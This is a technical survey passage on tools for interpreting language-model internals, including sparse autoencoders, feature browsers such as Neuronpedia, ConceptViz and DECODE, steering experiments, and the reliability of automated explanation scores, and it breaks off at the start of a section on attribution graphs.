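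The review shows that risky readings are common, but not how many false findings they have caused, because it checked only whether methods matched tasks. It did not account for the methods' settings, which the papers rarely reported. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in other fields, where researchers often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP work better for that task.

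### Checking a map

One remedy is to measure the distortion, for example by counting how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its ten nearest on the map. A high score supports conclusions about neighbours but not about the distance between clusters, so Jeon and colleagues advise choosing a measure that fits the question, then tuning the settings to improve that measure instead of the picture's appearance. *t-viSNE* (2020) describes a tool that shows where the map is distorted. It can colour each point by its share of the remaining loss, or by the density of its original neighbourhood, which the layout conceals.

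Analysts can also compare several layouts. A cluster that disappears with a new random start or a slightly different perplexity deserves little confidence. But a cluster that appears in many runs may still be an artifact, because some distortions are built into the method. In the example with the added constant, t-SNE has the same loss for both datasets, so no number of runs could distinguish them.

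Users can check how separate two clusters on a map are by comparing distances between the original vectors. A user who selected one of the two clusters here would find a distance of 100.005 within it and 100.5 to the other, a difference of half a percent. This check takes little computation and works for any projection, so a tool could run it automatically whenever someone selects a group of points.

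Even a real cluster may have no effect on the model's output, and the same is true of a word that the logit lens reads from a hidden state. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises using experiments to validate anything learned from a UMAP picture, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

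## Searching a language model's features by concept

Single neurons in language models are hard to label because most of them, like the image unit that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction, a pattern spread over many units. Gemma-2-2b's residual stream has room for at most 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap causes little interference as long as only a few properties are present at once. Each unit then takes part in many directions, which would explain why it responds to unrelated things.

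A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. Researchers record one layer's activations over a large amount of text, then train the SAE to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. This training does not change the language model.

### Rewriting activations as features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the active features back together:

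z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, z holds one number per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The function f sets most of z to zero. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, f keeps a value only if it reaches a threshold learned for that feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimizes:

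L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations x = (1.7, 1.1), and the SAE has three features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero, and every threshold is 1.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Activation z |
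|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Music | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Law | (−1, 0) | −1.70 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.02 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.62, 1.21), with a squared error of 0.02. Adding the music feature at 0.70 would raise the error to 0.32, because most of that 0.70 comes from the overlap between the two directions. The first unit is positive for both plants and music, so a person looking only at that unit couldn't tell them apart.

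The names in the table are the only unrealistic part of the example. Training produces directions and thresholds but not names, so a person or another program has to work out what each feature responds to.

### A page for every feature

Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each of millions of SAE features. Each page shows activating examples, a generated explanation, and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. It also charts how often the feature is active and lets visitors test the feature on their own text.

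For Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia computed every feature's activation at each token of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens. It keeps examples from several levels of activation, which avoids the problem of image tools that display only the top few photographs. A language model then writes an explanation of each feature. In one version, the model is given the 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

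The favoured tokens come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, W_U. This is essentially the logit lens applied to a feature instead of a hidden state, and it has the same weakness in early layers.

Two Neuronpedia pages show why a user should read more than a feature's explanation. A feature from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B has the explanation "give specific examples or details", and its most favoured token is "examples". A feature from layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B has almost the same explanation, "introducing specific examples", but its most favoured tokens are "at", "if", "an" and "for". The second feature might do something different, or the shortcut of finding favoured tokens through the output matrix might not work that early in the model.

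### From a typed word to one feature

Browsing features one by one is slow. Gemma Scope's smaller SAEs have 16,384 features per layer, and Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers, so there are 425,984 features to look through. Li and colleagues built ConceptViz, a tool that lets a user start from a concept and narrow the search in six linked views.

The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests clearer wording if the query is ambiguous (for example, "interest"). An OpenAI embedding model converts the query and each generated explanation into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The tool then compares the query's vector with each explanation's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

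Next, the tool finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features in the whole model whose explanations are closest to the query. For each of these sets, it ranks the layers by how many of the features belong to each layer's SAE, and then it averages each layer's three ranks. A layer that came first, fourth and fourth would have an average rank of 3. The top 10 favours layers with very close matches, while the top 1,000 favours layers with many loosely related features.

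After the user picks a layer, the tool draws a UMAP map of that layer's features, marks the query with a red pin, and labels each cluster with keywords. Zooming in splits the 10 broad clusters into 30 and then 90.

Clicking on a feature brings up its favoured tokens and a plot of sample passages. The vertical axis ranks the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and the horizontal axis ranks them by how closely their text embeddings match the explanation. If the explanation is good, the points should lie near the diagonal. Points far from it suggest specific errors:

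| | Passage resembles the explanation | Passage doesn't resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activation | The explanation fits | The explanation leaves something out |
| Weak activation | The explanation is too broad | The explanation fits |

The plot works best for features that respond to topics, because an embedding mostly captures what a text is about. If a feature responds to closing brackets, even a correct explanation would have an embedding unlike those of the passages. Points off the diagonal are therefore a reason to read the passages, not proof that the explanation is wrong.

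In the last two views, the user tests the interpretation. One shows the feature's activation at each token of any text the user types, and can suggest other features that are active on the same tokens. The other steers the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations:

h′ = h + αd

A positive strength α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The tool generates text at several strengths so the user can compare the results.

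### Two meanings of "plant"

In Li and colleagues' main example, a user searches for "plant" and accepts a longer query that mentions cultivation and agriculture. The closest matches are mostly in the early layers, so the user picks layer 4. On the map, the user zooms in from a scientific region to an environmental cluster and finds feature 983, which is explained as "references to plants and plant-related topics". Its top tokens include "plant", "plants" and "planted".

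One passage lies well off the plot's diagonal because it activates the feature strongly but bears little resemblance to the explanation. It uses "plant" to mean a factory. The user concludes that the feature mainly recognizes the word but is also associated with the botanical meaning, and further test sentences seem to support this.

The user then steers the model as it continues a sentence about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. Amplifying the feature produces more botanical vocabulary, while suppressing it shifts the text from plants towards the surroundings and the narrator's feelings.

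The factory passage was useful because it corrected an explanation that the other evidence had seemed to confirm. The steering result is weaker evidence than it may appear. A prompt about a garden already makes talk of plants likely, so it can't separate a feature for the word "plant" from a feature for vegetation. A prompt about a car company closing a site would have been more informative. Flowers in the amplified output would show that the botanical meaning is part of the feature's effect, while more factories would suggest that the word matters more.

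A second example compares two features in layer 11. Both respond to superheroes, but one also responds to Harry Potter and not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong. The user concludes that this feature covers characters from entertainment franchises. The comparison is clever because the two possible explanations predict different responses to these names.

### What twelve students thought of it

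Li and colleagues tested the system on 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, each student had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

The average rating for each of the ten questions was between 4.33 and 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ease of learning scored lowest. The steering view scored 4.58, although one student said it could take several attempts to find anything meaningful. The same student noticed that relevant and irrelevant features weren't always well separated on the map.

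These ratings show that people with the right background liked the tool, but not whether it helped anyone interpret a feature correctly. The paper doesn't report how many students found a suitable feature in the guided task or how long they took, and it doesn't compare the tool with searching on Neuronpedia.

### A map of descriptions

ConceptViz places each feature on its map according to the embedding of an explanation generated by a language model. It does not use the features' directions, so the map does not directly show how the model organizes concepts. Two features are neighbours because their explanations have similar embeddings, and UMAP adds some distortion to the layout.

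A wrong explanation therefore puts a feature in the wrong place on the map, with no sign of the error. Feature 983 appears in the environmental cluster, and the map doesn't show that it responds to factories, so a person searching for industrial sites would probably miss it. The layer ranking has the same limitation because it counts matching explanations. A layer could rank first for "plant" even if the model doesn't do most of its plant processing there.

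Users may also treat a feature's position as independent evidence of its meaning, even though the cluster labels come from the same explanations they are trying to check. In the superhero example, the tool found three other features that were active on superhero names. The user doubted them because they lay in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific. The paper describes checking only one of the three, which did have incoherent activating examples.

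A later tool's map probably contains errors that form a pattern. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 by their explanations. When asking GPT-5 mini to explain a feature, the researchers put double angle brackets around the tokens that activated it. Several explanations mention double angle brackets, and the map has a group of features for placeholder markers of this kind. The original texts might have contained such brackets, but GPT-5 mini seems more likely to have described the researchers' highlighting.

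The alternative is to map the feature directions themselves, as *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does for Gemma-2-2b. A search for "fox" returned features for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour in the model's geometry was a feature for wolves. A map of explanations would probably have put Fox News near other broadcasters and hidden this relationship.

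The tool also draws a network in which each node is a group of features that are close in the original space, with lines between groups that share members. One node contained three features about music albums. Two of these were each other's nearest neighbours, but UMAP had distorted the distance between them. The tool still uses explanations to decide which features to display, so a feature with a bad explanation may never appear. Neuronpedia offers a search that avoids this problem by running the user's text through the model and listing the most active features.

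### What steering can test

Like the logit lens, activating examples can't show whether a feature affects what the model writes. Steering tests this by changing the activations along one direction while keeping the prompt and weights fixed, so any consistent change in the output must come from that edit.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduces SAEs for seven Qwen models, describes a model that drifted into Chinese while answering in English. The Qwen team ranked the features by their activation on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then stayed in English. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce Chinese, but it doesn't explain why the model switched languages, because blocking the Chinese output would have fixed the answer whatever the cause.

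In the garden example, adding a feature's direction can show that the feature can produce plant words, but the model may rely on other features when it writes about plants on its own. Suppressing the feature is a better test of whether the model needs it, though even this can mislead when several features have similar effects.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, associated with philosophy of mind, wonder at the cosmos, and statements about being an AI. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together reduced the same texts to bare sentence structures full of placeholders in 7 of 72 completions. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did so in only 6 of 2,400, so the size of the edit alone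 does not explain the effect.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. The third feature's activating examples suggested that it represented disclaimers, such as statements that the speaker is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. It gave none at a strength of +1000. At +500, it replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B-it, suppressing a similar feature cleanly replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". Someone who tested only one strength could have confirmed the original label and missed the change in voice.

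It isn't clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent case, but steering strong enough to change the style had usually already damaged the text. The edit at +500 was about a third as long as a typical activation vector in the prompts. Standard checks for loops and very short answers detected no damage even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Random directions also reduced variety, so a comparison with unsteered text, as in ConceptViz, can't separate a feature's own effect from general disruption. Adding a random direction of the same length would be a useful control.

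Another difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can have a coherent effect without always making the same tokens more likely. For instance, a feature for copying the previous name would favour different words in different texts. Each feature therefore needs to be tested on several prompts, with several answers generated at each strength because the model's output also varies by chance.

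Researchers who select features by a statistical score, without testing them by steering, can badly misjudge the features' effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to select features with the measured effects of small steering edits. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and across the four sets of results they had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs.

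### Are the features real?

Everything on a feature page depends on the SAE having found directions the model uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the SAE's directions with, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and the results so far are mixed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of its two settings, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that mostly don't match the ones that produced them.

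They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the encoder or the directions at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on how well generated explanations predicted activations (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). So a convincing explanation and a successful edit aren't enough to show that training found meaningful directions. One of the three restricted versions still had considerable room to learn, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, and a direction can do that while reaching 0.6 with an unrelated target.

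Better measurement would help, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the field's standard test suite has problems too. Scores on two of the six measures could get worse as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained for longer. When similar SAEs were compared, the one that scored best on many measures depended on the random seed used in training.

SAEs have also disappointed in practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised by tricks that weren't in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations, was nearly perfect. A classifier using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features did noticeably worse than the probe on the new tricks. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research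 because of this and similar work elsewhere. Google DeepMind still published SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models afterward, some with a million features, and its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends them for finding features connected to particular behaviours.

The best recent evidence in favour of SAEs suggests that poor labels and poor feature choices explain part of their bad record. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of Gemma-2-9b to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the closest matches. They tested steering with a benchmark in which a language model grades the steered text on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. For tags from several forums, these features did about as well as LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model with little compute, and much better than 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels.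 The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement didn't come only from the new labels.

Simply asking the model to mention baseball still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in products. Their result supports using carefully selected features to study a model, but it provides little evidence about the average feature a person finds while browsing.

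*Position* (2025) argues that most of the negative results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues' project supports this somewhat. They used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and corrected the data before training the probes. They add that they could plausibly have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

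On this view, searching for a concept isn't the best use of an SAE, because a user who already knows the concept can often collect examples and train a probe. The most useful discovery in the "plant" example was the factory passage, which the user hadn't searched for and the explanation had left out.

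## Checking the explanations that feature browsers display

Visitors to Neuronpedia and users of ConceptViz usually read a feature's generated explanation first. A language model called the explainer writes it. If the page also shows a score for the explanation, a language model called the scorer probably produced it, though some projects use the same model for both jobs. The explainer and the scorer both work without a correct answer to refer to.

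Scoring isn't completely circular, because the scorer has to predict real activations. A plainly wrong explanation should therefore get a low score. But the test covers only the passages somebody chose to include, and an explanation that misses part of a feature's behaviour can still do well.

### How one model grades another's explanation

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 read an explanation and predict the activation at every token of some passages. The correlation between its predictions and the real activations became known as the simulation score. Simulation is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced several cheaper tests, including these three:

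- Detection: the scorer reads the explanation and some passages, and says which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The result is the fuzz score.
- Embedding: a small model converts the explanation and the passages into vectors. The score is the probability that a random activating passage is closer to the explanation than a random non-activating one.

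A perfect result is 1 on each test, and guessing gives about 0.5.

Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river. The explanation "rivers" should do well on detection because it identifies the right passages, but less well on fuzzing because it doesn't specify which token matters. The explanation "the word 'bank'" should do well on both, even though it wrongly includes banks that lend money, because passages picked at random seldom mention a bank. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a harder test, in which people had to choose between a passage that activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that didn't.

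Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. They estimated that fuzzing or detection with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $600–700 per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

### What a good score is worth

Language models seem reasonably competent at this kind of judgement, and the weaknesses are mostly in the tests. In a small blind study in *RouterInterp* (2026), a scorer agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

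Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined how the software behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests marks tokens. For GPT-2 small, activating passages had 1.9 marked tokens on average and the others had 3.6. A rule that counted the marks, without reading the explanation or the text, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating passages and on the others) of 0.969. The language models that read everything scored 0.838.

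Chen's rule had an advantage because its input included the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The result for Gemma was inconclusive.

Chen found no sign that the scorers were counting marks, and removing the clue hardly changed the results of the one scorer tested this way. The explanations also contained some information about the features. When Chen cut passages at random places to remove another clue, simulated activations had a correlation of 0.33 with the real ones, compared with 0.01 when the explanations were shuffled among features. But treating a score such as 0.84 as a grade for the explanation is a problem, because a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

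A similar problem affects the detection test in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE benchmarks. The test gives the judge 14 passages per feature, ten of them chosen at random. Since a random passage rarely activates a given feature, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the passages, the random sample, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. On a new random sample from the same source, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

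Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when the explanation was only paraphrased. Stable differences between features accounted for about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, but more than 80% of the variation in detection scores. Yet fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings. A score may separate good explanations from bad ones across a varied set of features and still be too noisy to rank similar explanations.

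Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a feature responds. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave each of 80 artificial features two explanations, a correct one and one that swapped strong and medium activations. The correct explanation scored higher on yes-or-no tests for at most 22 features. When the scorer had to rank three passages by activation, the correct explanation scored higher for all 80.

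Even an accurate explanation may describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The fuzz scores were often similar to those for trained models, especially when the models were large. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to explain. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder of their restricted SAEs at random values, roughly 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

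### Bringing a person back in

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a visual analytics system for checking explanations by hand and apply it to all 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on layer 31 of the Gemma-2-9b language model. Each feature comes with 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation range. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each write an explanation of the feature, and each explanation has a detection, a fuzz and an embedding score.

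With no correct answers available, DECODE measures how far the explainers agree. It splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings. With N explainers, of whom Eₖ contributed to group k, the formula is

Sₖ = (Eₖ − 1) / (N − 1) × Wₖ

S = (S₁ + S₂ + …) / N

Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in the group. The weights of each explainer's phrases sum to 1, so a long explanation doesn't count for more than a short one.

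Suppose the three explanations are "missing items", "things that are absent" and "legal citations", and the tool groups the first two together. That group has two explainers and a weight of 2, so its score is (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) × 2 = 1. "Legal citations" has one explainer, so its score is zero. The feature's consensus score is (1 + 0) / 3, or one third. If the tool had grouped all three explanations together, the consensus score would have been 1.

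Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between people working separately, because the models may share blind spots. For this reason, Kim and colleagues use the detection, fuzz and embedding scores as a second check. But Llama, which wrote one of the explanations, also scored all of them.

The user works through three questions. The first is whether features with similar directions represent different things. To help the user judge, the tool takes pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.40 and shows their activating examples together. The second question is whether a single feature's explanation fits its examples, and the third is what went wrong if it doesn't. Every feature ends up in one of five categories.

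| Category | Meaning | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Well-explained | The explanations match the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | Explainer |
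| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

Knowing the source of a bad explanation matters because the remedies differ. A better prompt might fix an explanation that leaves out a prefix, but changing the prompt won't help if the examples have no pattern.

### Every word but "state"

One expert who tested the system compared two features. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". The expert labelled the pair as incoherent splitting because feature 13143 seemed to cover every word with the prefix except "state".

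Each feature's explanation was accurate when read alone. A feature for "state" is reasonable, and "words beginning with 'sta'" fits all the examples for feature 13143. The exception doesn't appear on that feature's page, which shows only examples that activate the feature. Someone who used feature 13143 to find words with this prefix would miss "state", which is probably one of the most common.

Zhang and Wang found a similar pair in another model, with one feature for "the" and another for words like "his" and "whose". Adding either feature's direction had a similar effect on the model's output, although the two features were rarely active together. They also found that 21.5% of feature pairs with similar directions were active in largely separate places. Some of these divisions may not be arbitrary, but they seem common enough to make DECODE's side-by-side comparison worthwhile.

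Another way to find such gaps is to write new text that should activate a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote such texts, and human raters examined 62 that did not activate the intended feature. They judged 79% of these to be indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. So the failures were mostly due to the features rather than to badly written texts.

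### Reading the explanation before the evidence

DECODE places the activating examples above the explanations where users judge whether the explanations fit, so that users can form their own view first. One of the three experts read the explanations first anyway. For feature 10361, this expert saw the word "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert later looked more closely, noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to well-explained. The same thing happened with two other features.

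Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that an early piece of information has too much influence on a later judgement. Here, anchoring made the expert reject good explanations, apparently by narrowing the search to a particular word. The other two experts looked at the examples first and showed no sign of anchoring. With only three people, the difference could have been due to the individuals rather than the order in which they read.

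Explanations can also help when the examples are confusing. Another expert couldn't find a pattern for feature 582, took the hypothesis "careful examination of records" from the explanations, and rejected it after rechecking the examples. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make users look at the evidence first, but DECODE itself puts an explanation above the examples when users compare pairs. Many people read a feature page in the same order.

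### From a hundred labels to 16,384

Each expert spent about two hours on the task and gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, less than 1% of the total. A classifier labelled the rest.

The classifier takes each feature as a list of 11 numbers that summarize its explanation scores, the explainers' agreement and its activations. It takes each pair of features as a list of eight numbers. The main classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between items with different labels, then labels the remaining items by which side they fall on.

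The tool also chooses which items the user should label. It starts with typical items from different parts of the data, then shows items close to the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. Finally, it shows items on which two other kinds of classifier disagree with the main one. A chart shows how many predictions change after each new label, which helps the user decide when to stop labeling.

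This method assumes that features with similar numbers belong in the same category. But the classifier doesn't take the passages as input, so it can't detect a prefix they share. It also relies partly on the explanation scores. Two of the three experts gave these scores little or no weight, and the third checked them but never changed a label because of them.

### How good were the labels?

To evaluate the labels, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. One author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately, without seeing the experts' labels. The author then read the model's reasons and decided the final labels. The reference labels are therefore one person's judgment, formed with a language model's help.

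They measured agreement with the reference by macro-F1. For one category, precision is the share of features given the label that belong there, and recall is the share of features belonging there that received the label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, for example, give an F1 of 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so the missed-context category, with 11 features, counts as much as a category with many more.

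| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DECODE's default thresholds, with no person involved | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, labels made by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, labels made by the classifier | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' hand-made labels were far better than the ones their classifiers extrapolated from them. Combining the experts raises the score a lot in the table, mainly because every feature in the reference set has a label from at least one expert, so the three together never needed the classifiers. Their combined score of 0.62 is within the range that single experts scored on hand-made labels alone (0.60–0.65). Replacing the classifiers' labels with hand-made ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added only nine. For the other 16,000 or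 so features, combining the experts would only mean combining their classifiers.

The classifier may do better on those features than it did here. The tool selects difficult cases for people to label, so the reference set probably has a higher proportion of them than the SAE as a whole.

Individual experts scored hardly better overall than the thresholds, but they made very different errors. The thresholds caught only 10% of the features with noisy activation and labelled 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts caught 67–87%. But the experts recognized only 55–75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the thresholds, and found fewer of the incoherent splits. For someone who wants a list of features to rely on, the experts' errors are less harmful, since wrongly discarding a good feature usually does less damage than trusting a meaningless one.

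The thresholds were a fairly weak baseline. A feature needed an average explanation score of only 0.35 to count as well-explained, although guessing should give about 0.5. Kim and colleagues had chosen this setting to decide which features people should inspect, not to give final labels.

### How many features make sense?

After the classifier ran, 45–51% of the features were in the well-explained category and 43–46% were in the noisy-activation category across the three experts' results. The number in the missed-syntax category ranged from 70 to 1,187, so the system can't yet reliably identify what an explainer overlooked.

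The share of well-explained features is a rough estimate because it comes almost entirely from the classifier, which extended one expert's 41 hand-approved features to 8,403. The finding that the SAE causes most of the failures has better support. Among features that the experts placed in one of the last three failure categories (missed syntax, missed context or noisy activation), 69–81% were noisy. These features weren't a random sample, but the result doesn't depend on the classifier.

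Some of the noisy features may still have a clear function. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in the next layer of the same model that makes it produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate this feature have no simple pattern, so someone who saw only those passages might well call it noisy. Kim and colleagues accept that features like this, and those that respond to several unrelated things, may need a category of their own. Steering could help to identify features like the reputation one, but DECODE doesn't offer it.

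*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic method for separating bad explanations from bad features. The method uses steering, and it also has a language model write new passages from the explanation and rate how well natural passages fit it. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". The natural passages that activated the feature contained the word "belt", but new sentences about belts didn't activate it, which showed that the explanation was too broad. Another feature's explanation described its main concept correctly, but many unrelated passages also activated the feature, so the problem was with the feature. This diagnosis is more informative than a single score, although a language model still makes the judgements.

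A feature might also have a pattern that people can recognize but not easily put into words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested for this by asking people to find the odd one out among five passages, four of which activated a feature. Over 56 features of a small model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and scored below 30% on only one feature in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's scores.

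That result is much more favourable than DECODE's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The models were different, the human participants were the researchers themselves, and spotting an odd passage is easier than deciding whether an explanation covers 20 examples. The result still suggests that some features an expert would call noisy have a pattern, and that a tool could include this test without needing an explanation.

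Counting every feature equally can also mislead, because some contribute far more to the activations than others. In over 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the quarter of features with the largest average share of the total activation had slightly worse explanations than the rest. A scorer put three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for these features and 64.1% for the others. The difference didn't appear in every type of SAE, but these features are the most likely to matter when someone traces how a model reached an answer.

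## Graphs that trace one answer through the model

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which of the thousands of features active on a single prompt led the model to its answer, and how they affected each other. A feature page shows what one feature responds to across many texts, but not these influences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers at Anthropic build attribution graphs. Summit drew its attribution graphs from features that were often active for a whole class of images, whereas Anthropic's graphs show an estimate of how much each feature contributed to one particular answer.

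### A stand-in that is easier to trace

The feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle. Their units are hard to label, and their calculations are nonlinear, so there is no simple way to divide a block's output among its inputs. Researchers therefore train a substitute called a transcoder. Like an SAE, it uses only a few active features at a time, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs. In tests on an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that they did about as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

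Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones. One feature can therefore replace a series of similar features that pass the same information along. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

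Replacing every feed-forward block with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with a 10-million-feature transcoder matched the original's top prediction on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

To study one prompt, the team builds a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one, and it fixes the attention weights and scaling factors at the values the original model computed. Fixing these values makes the influence of one feature on the next linear, so contributions add up. This construction guarantees the match, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

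### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms, and the leading candidates for the next token. A feature that is active on three tokens counts as three nodes. Each edge from a source s to a target t has a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds directly to the target's input, along paths through the residual stream and attention heads but not through other features. An error node has no activation of its own, so its edge is computed directly from the error term.

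The edges into a feature add up to its total input. In this made-up example, the target is a feature that makes the word "Austin" more likely.

| Source | Activation | w | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
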